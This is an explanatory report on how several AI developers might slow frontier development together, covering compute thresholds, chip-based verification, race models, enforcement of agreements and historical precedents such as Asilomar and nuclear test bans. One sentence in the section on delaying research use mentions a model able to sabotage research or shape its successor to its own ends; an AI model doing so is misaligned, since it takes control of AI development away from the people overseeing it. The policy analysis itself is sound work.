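# Can many AI projects be made to slow down together? Monitoring training runs, banning them, and agreeing without a central authority

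## What slowing AI development would require

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which run chatbots, coding assistants and other products. Proposals to slow AI development ask those companies, or the states they work in, to limit how fast or how far the best models improve, usually to give safety work time to catch up. An open letter called for a pause in 2023, and by 2026 some heads of AI companies also wanted a slowdown, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so most proposals ask several developers to slow down together. How to arrange that depends on how companies build models and on what outsiders can count during the process.

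### Training runs and who carries them out

A model is a very long list of numbers, plus a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random. Software feeds the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. A *training run* is the computation that produces a model in this way or adds to an existing model's abilities. The largest runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months.

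A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Next comes *post-training*, much of which is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's numbers to favour whatever scored well. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during post-training.

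*Inference* means running a finished model to get answers or work out of it. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips, often in the same buildings. Post-training also involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts to be scored. So finding AI chips in a building isn't enough to tell whether a training run is going on there.

*Frontier developers* are organisations that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that the five with the most computing power are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. The leading Chinese laboratories have fewer chips but still compete on capability, so a list of the developers with the most chips leaves out some whose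 absence from a slowdown would matter.

The cost of frontier AI development keeps most other developers out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and similar firms. These firms have their own records, separate from the developers'.

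### Counting the size of a run

Developers and regulators usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is one *FLOP* ("floating-point operation"). The totals are large, so people write them as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The largest publicly known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

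A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" and its provider takes on extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training computation as the most suitable measure now available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it rises with ability and risk and regulators can quantify it. The paper supports using a threshold as a filter, so that models above it get a closer look. A ban would rely more heavily on the threshold, because a developer just under it would avoid the ban entirely.

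A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. If the trend Epoch AI extrapolated continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

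Nobody outside a data centre can see a FLOP, so it helps to turn the count into chips and days:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds)

The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. It can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so a common assumption, used in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, is that they average 40% of their peak. At that rate, one H100 does 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take one chip nearly 800 years, or about 2,900 chips a hundred days.

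The training run for Meta's largest Llama 3 model roughly matches this arithmetic. Meta used about 16,000 H100s at roughly 40% utilization, for a total of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives 72 days, and the run took about two months.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power for those chips | Time on 1.7 million H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 25 minutes |
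| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 4 hours |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | 41 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 145 megawatts | 8½ days |

The power column uses a ratio from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No developer would use its whole fleet for one run, but the column shows how small a run of 10^25 FLOP has become compared with the computing power a leading company owns or rents.

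Developers also train on Google's and Amazon's own chips and on newer Nvidia ones, so analysts express a mixed fleet in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI calculates this from each chip's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit arithmetic. The 10^15 above is the H100's 16-bit rate, and a developer that manages to train in 8 bits gets up to twice as much computing from the same chip. The share of the peak rate that training achieves also varies. Epoch AI has assumed 15 to 35% in estimates that cover the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. At those shares, the figure of 2,900 chips would rise to between 3,300 and 7,700. The conversion is accurate to within a factor of two or three.

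### A halt, a cap, a slower pace and a delay

People who say they want to slow AI down may have quite different rules in mind.

A *halt* stops the improvement of frontier models for some period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe a version that covers models a company keeps for internal use as well as those it sells. They think it would be fairly easy to enforce, since a regulator could require companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. They see it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would halt AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

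A *cap on size* forbids any training run above a compute threshold but lets a company train as many models as it likes below it. Those models can keep improving, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability (most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan). A cap below the size of past runs can therefore look like a halt when it takes effect but restrict developers much less a few years later.

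A *slower pace*, or *pacing*, lets capabilities grow, but more gradually. One method is to move chips from research to customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that puts 66% of its computing power into capabilities research when unrestrained. Under pacing, it puts 20% into that research and 51% into serving customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much stricter split, with at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company must publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A cap that rises on a schedule would also be a form of pacing. If the permitted size of a run doubled each year, the fivefold growth that has been taking one year would take about two years and four months.

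A *delay before research use* restricts what a developer does with a trained model, but not the size of its training runs. It is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each new model is immediately used to develop its successor, the cycle can become too fast for people to check. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for research. That would also postpone the point at which a model is capable of sabotaging the research or shaping the next model to its own ends. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. A delay slows a developer only to the extent that its research depends on the newest model, so two weeks may barely slow a company whose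 older models are already good at research.

Supporting one of these aims does not mean supporting the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing and for a speed limit on self-improvement but calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What any of these limits needs

Each of the four aims needs a quantity to limit, a way for others to see it, a rule with consequences, and enough participants.

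A limit may be set in FLOP, months, or a share of a company's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a compute threshold can cap either the total number of operations or the number of operations per second. Enforcing a cap on the total requires tracking what a data centre does over time, because 2,900 chips running for 100 days perform the same 10^25 FLOP as 29,000 chips running for ten days. A cap on speed applies to the installation as it stands. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit the danger itself, for instance by requiring each company to impose less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. They concede that such assessments are subjective, which makes the scheme more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

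*Verification* means checking that another party is keeping a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what outsiders could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, how the developer splits it between training and inference, and where the chips are. The list leaves out the inner workings of models, since even their developers cannot reliably read them. This is a large part of why proposals motivated by concern about capabilities so often limit computation instead.

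The board describes one way to enforce registration by controlling access to chips. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firm renting out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access. A developer that failed to register could not rent chips from participating firms, though the board acknowledges that it could still rent them in a country outside the scheme.

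How many participants a slowdown needs depends on how long it has to last and how far behind the non-participants are. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would catch up before a slowdown by American companies alone had lasted long enough. But Lifland and colleagues expect that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Computing hardware is also spread well beyond the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for other things, such as choosing what people see in their social media feeds, but owners can put their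 chips to new uses.

### Agreeing without a central authority

AI developers that agree to slow down may have no way to enforce the agreement, whereas a court can enforce an ordinary contract between two firms. This enforcement problem is different in kind for companies than for states.

A government could order all the AI developers on its territory to slow down and punish any that refused. Lifland and colleagues believe that the United States could do this today with little preparation. Until a government does so, companies can rely only on each other's promises, which competition law may prevent them from making. If one company breaks its promise, the others cannot fine it, but they can publicize the breach or abandon their own slowdown.

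The United Nations can host a treaty or an inspectorate, but it cannot force the United States or China to stop a training run. The parties would have to enforce the treaty themselves, by threatening to resume training, cut off chips or impose sanctions if another party breaks it. These threats work only if each side can detect a breach in time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that it may be hard to find a third party that everyone trusts to check compliance, and that rivals would need hardware able to detect tampering. Experts disagree widely about whether states could use the chips themselves to verify compliance. The most optimistic estimate the board reports is that this technology could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it cannot be done.

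### Why proposals turn to chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. Most proposals focus on the chips, because they have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone who has them can copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out four properties that make chips governable: regulators can count them and measure their speed; large training runs gather thousands of them in one place, where they draw a conspicuous amount of electricity; suppliers can refuse to deliver them; and very few firms make them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron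 produce that high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a monitor could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and that in the worst case governments could halt production. Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing power at two of xAI's data centres.

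According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that no dangerous development was happening in secret if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were doing something harmless. It also warns that developers may one day be able to use other kinds of hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would end the control that a concentrated supply chain now offers. A more immediate problem is that controlling the factories affects only new chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, nearly 7,000 times the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10^25 FLOP.

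## A model of the race, and what changes as developers are added

A common worry about AI competition is that each developer will cut safety because it expects its rivals to, a pattern known as a *race to the bottom*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Economists and political scientists have since changed the model's assumptions to see which of its conclusions still hold. Adding developers usually makes the race more dangerous in these models. It can also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep, but both effects have exceptions.

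### Teams, skill and precautions

In the 2013 model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

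The maximum skill, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If µ is 10, teams often differ in skill by several points, so that one point seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.5, teams differ in skill by at most half a point, so the point gained by dropping every precaution outweighs any difference in skill.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

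Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that teams might reach it step by step, with one team reducing its safety a little and the others responding, until no team gains by reducing safety further. The level of safety at which they stop depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival succeed. The price is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when

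s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

A given cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning equally, however many rivals it has. The number of teams changes only how often the team bears the added risk, which is half the time with one rival and one time in twenty with nineteen.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1), again with a maximum of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the biggest risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency.

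If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ points, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to 1. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would gain by dropping enough of its own to overtake.

Putting e = 1 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams |
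| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 2, nothing | 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| µ = 2, own capability | 33% | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| µ = 2, everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| µ = 10, nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| µ = 10, own capability | 1.3% | 0.5% | 9% | 52% |
| µ = 10, everyone's capability | 10% | 22% | 38% | 58% |

Adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are public. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, it either raises the risk or leaves it at zero. The risk falls only in the fifth row, where teams know just their own capability and going from two teams to five cuts it by more than half. In that case a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. The improvement doesn't last, because the safety formula divides by a number that grows with n, so with enough teams even quite capable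 ones cut corners on safety.

More information raises the risk because a team can see when cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to allow for the likelihood that a small cut in safety would not change the result. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has no such reason for caution. The risk in the public rows also rises steadily as teams are added, because the best two teams are then closer together. With µ = 10, the average gap between them is 3.3 points with two teams and half a point with twenty. But public information is not always the most dangerous condition. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

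Reducing enmity (e) between teams lowers the risk of disaster whenever that risk is above zero. For five teams with µ = 2, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and from 67% to about 45% in the other two information conditions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams.

The model also shows why an agreement would be attractive. When the teams have no information, each has a 1/n chance of winning at any safety level they all share, so lowering safety together improves nobody's odds. If they could all commit to s = 1, each would keep the same chance of winning and there would be no danger. But wherever the equilibrium safety level is below 1, each team would gain by leaving the agreement while the others stayed in.

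### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with luck affecting the outcome. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. With m = 1, a state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time. With m = 6, it wins 95% of the time, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

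In this version, more decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small advantage is worth more. The conclusion about information also changes, and public information is now riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high (above about m = 6 in the plotted case). When the two states learn each other's capabilities, they both cut fewer corners if their capabilities are far apart and more if they are close. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

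One of their historical examples is the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that openness might have prevented the rush. Their own figures weaken the example, since the United States built more than 1,000 by 1965, most of them after learning that it was ahead.

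They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's and enmity is at its maximum, states that know nothing about capabilities choose half the safety level they otherwise would, unless that level was already at its ceiling. Each state bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the danger.

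### Racing on speed

A slowdown limits speed, but in these models speed is only a by-product of skimping on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models speed directly. Each company, or lab, chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. With a larger share, the lab takes less time to reach AI that surpasses human experts, and it has better odds of winning a commercial prize. But it also has less time for safety research before each new level of capability, and a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all of them.

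Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For N labs, this hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly rate at which labs discount the future, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. N multiplies r because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it adds. The other term is the fear of losing the prize to a rival. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest for the prize. Labs that chose one speed together would have a hurdle of just r, 0.25% a month, since a delay that applies to all of them changes nobody's odds.

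| | Computing power for capabilities research | Months to AI that surpasses experts | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and set κ so that three labs would choose a research share of 50%. The table therefore shows how the outcome would shift from that starting point if the number of labs changed or a common rule applied, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

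Even the direction of the shift depends on the assumption that a fourth lab adds no danger of its own, because Gan spreads a fixed total over however many labs there are. If every lab instead brings its own danger, the hurdle hardly moves, going from 7.5% for two labs to 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. In a crowded field, each lab's chance of the prize is worth little compared with the business it would keep anyway, so an extra lab needn't make the others go faster. The total danger still rises from one lab to five, simply because more labs are doing dangerous work.

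*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms. The firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them.

In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by putting everything else into research. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with the business each lab has whoever wins. Otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than three times as large as that business when there are three labs, eight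 times when there are four, and fifteen times when there are five. A lab can therefore expect to achieve less by going first as the number of labs grows.

### Keeping an agreement that nobody enforces

All these models have developers choose once. Real developers would have to keep an agreement month after month, and each could respond to what the others had done. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Suppose a member receives R in each period in which everyone keeps the agreement, T in each period in which it secretly breaks the agreement, and P in each period after the agreement has collapsed, with T the largest and P the smallest. A payoff one period later is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the others need k periods to discover a breach and then give up on the agreement for good, the cheat collects T for k periods and P forever after. Keeping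 the agreement is at least as good if

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

To illustrate with invented numbers, let R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the agreement holds only if members discover a breach within six periods. Suppose more developers join and R falls to 2, perhaps because each gets a smaller share of the benefits or has to pay to watch more rivals. The right-hand side rises to 0.75, so members have to discover a breach within two periods.

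The weight on the future, δ, matters just as much. With R back at 3 and δ at 0.7, members have only one period. A developer that expects someone to win the race within a year would have a low δ, because it expects few later periods in which anyone could punish it. If a secret lead were enough to win outright, P would never arrive, so the threat of collapse would deter nobody.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar condition in a model built for AI. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race no matter how quickly each learns of the other's progress. If it is high enough, they can sustain a safe pace no matter how slowly they learn of it. At intermediate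 levels of danger, they can sustain a safe pace only if each firm's internal progress becomes visible to the other within a certain time. Even then, quick detection doesn't guarantee restraint, because a firm that expects its rival to race still does best by racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can stop but cannot start again. In this model, if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever. But faster detection also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If everyone sees every stop immediately, the paper's argument that firms will eventually stop works for any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, and the last one left prefers to stop too.

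These results are consistent with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because they concern a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, whereas here firms learn whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain. The ideal monitor would report only compliance. That may be hard to arrange, since figures on how much computing power a developer uses for training also give rivals some idea of how capable its next model will be.

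The number of members matters in a simpler way if an agreement fails as soon as any member breaks it. If each member has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 77% with five members and 36% with twenty. This too is only an illustration, and independence is its weakest assumption, because developers watch one another and a common inspector or a shared fear would affect all of them at once. Without independence, the chance that all twenty comply could be anywhere from zero to 95%. An agreement can also survive a breach by a member too far behind to matter.

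### The developers of late 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on the definition used. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names eleven main labs: five American, five Chinese and the French company Mistral. It leaves out China's Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are now among the strongest. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, uses a much broader definition, under which developers released 164 frontier models in 2025, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. It measures concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' percentage shares, and gets about 490, roughly what twenty developers of equal size would produce. If each developer independently has a 95%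 chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 81% for four developers, 57% for eleven and 36% for twenty.

Followers are a few months behind. Many of them release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best of these on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. These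 comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any lead a developer has in models it hasn't released.

The leading developers appear to be in the kind of close race in which public information is most dangerous. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported October scores of 58 for Anthropic's best model, 55 for Moonshot's, and 53 for OpenAI's and Google's on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. These scores are public, but outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models, so the real situation is somewhere between private and public information.

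The assumption that the first developer to finish wins everything fits poorly so far. Customers can switch to a model that arrives three months later, and in Gan's calculations a lead of that length multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by only about 1.25. Recursive self-improvement could change this if a developer slightly ahead could use its models to pull further ahead. The more likely that seems, the more reason there is to treat the race as highly decisive and to expect a race to the bottom.

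The assumption that only the winner can cause harm also doesn't fit current AI development well. Several companies have powerful models in use at the same time, which resembles the more dangerous version of the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Developers also don't feel the same enmity towards every rival, since American companies share a government and a market with each other but not with Chinese ones.

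The 2013 model also assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others'. In reality followers learn from leaders, which is why Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of two countries, assumes that a follower gets most of its early progress this way. If so, the leaders could pause for longer than 93 days before being overtaken. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, a follower that is only moderately hostile avoids acting recklessly until it has caught up.

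By the model's numbers, then, an agreement among the four providers of closed models looks favorable, but it would leave out Moonshot, which is about three months behind. That gap also gives a rough idea of how quickly cheating must be detected. At the current pace, a developer that cheated unnoticed for three months while the others stood still would advance by about as much as the best closed models now lead the best open-weight one.

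## Earlier halts and limits: gene splicing, nuclear tests and biological weapons

Scientists and governments have tried before to halt or limit dangerous technologies. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union capped the size of their underground nuclear tests, and a treaty banned biological weapons without any means of checking compliance. These cases give some idea of how quickly a breach is discovered and how the other parties respond. Arms control has also shaped proposals for AI, including a draft treaty on large training runs and Amodei's comparison with limits on missiles.

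### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was studying a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and in 1971 his student Janet Mertz planned to copy the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. The technique soon became much simpler, and in 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

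The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The group asked only for careful thought about experiments that put ordinary animal genes into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

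About 150 scientists attended that meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries, including the Soviet Union. In a show of hands on the last morning, 27 February 1975, an overwhelming majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should go on with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement. An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

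The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers (P4), and to a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The halt lasted seven months, but NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978, so the restrictions lasted more than four years in all.

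According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. That is impressive for a request with no penalty, but it covered only a few kinds of experiment, and scientists knew that a meeting within months would reconsider it. Cheating would also have brought little benefit, because biologists competed for credit, which they could get only by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them.

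Funding mattered more for the rules that came afterwards. NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw funding from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines. It was also the main sponsor of the Asilomar meeting. The scientists also had reason to agree because outsiders might otherwise decide for them. On the third evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers explained how a court might hold researchers liable for an accident, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Congress later considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

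The commercial stakes were small when the pause began, but they grew fast. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what followed. Boyer and a venture capitalist founded Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting clones before eventually destroying them. The affair raised doubts about whether the university could patent its work.

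The NIH guidelines were strict about natural animal DNA because nobody knew what else a fragment might contain. Genentech lawfully avoided both the guidelines and the need for a P4 laboratory when Boyer hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines did not bind privately funded research anyway. Stanford said it would require companies that licensed its patent to follow them, but Yi finds little evidence that this controlled what anyone did.

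The biologists' example may not carry over to AI. They paused before there was an industry, whereas AI developers already have billions of dollars at stake and can profit from a model without publishing how they made it. None of these developers depends on a government grant, but they do depend on suppliers, and cutting off a rule-breaker's rented chips would work much like withdrawing a grant. That would help enforce official rules, but it would not make a voluntary pause easier, since chip-rental firms lose money when they turn a customer away.

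### Nuclear tests

The nuclear powers also began with a voluntary halt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the halt rested on public statements with various caveats. France had made no such promise and carried out four tests in 1960 and 1961. The Soviet Union had warned that French testing might force it to resume, and on 30 August 1961 it announced that it would. It exploded a bomb two days later, and the United States resumed within two weeks. The moratorium had lasted almost three years, and the only penalty for ending it was that the other side could resume testing too.

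Underground testing was the main obstacle to a permanent ban. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but one underground can look like a small earthquake. In 1958 experts from eight Eastern and Western countries designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and agreed that inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. New American data then showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. The United States eventually offered to accept as few as seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

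In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. Both sides already trusted their own systems to detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. It forbids every nuclear explosion in those places, including peaceful ones, which would have been hard to distinguish from weapons tests. Leaving out underground tests made a quick agreement possible, but it also let the powers go on developing weapons underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, though it made testing much more expensive for newcomers.

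A second treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defence secretary insisted overnight on at least 150. The limit took effect only in 1976, which left nearly two years for testing larger warheads.

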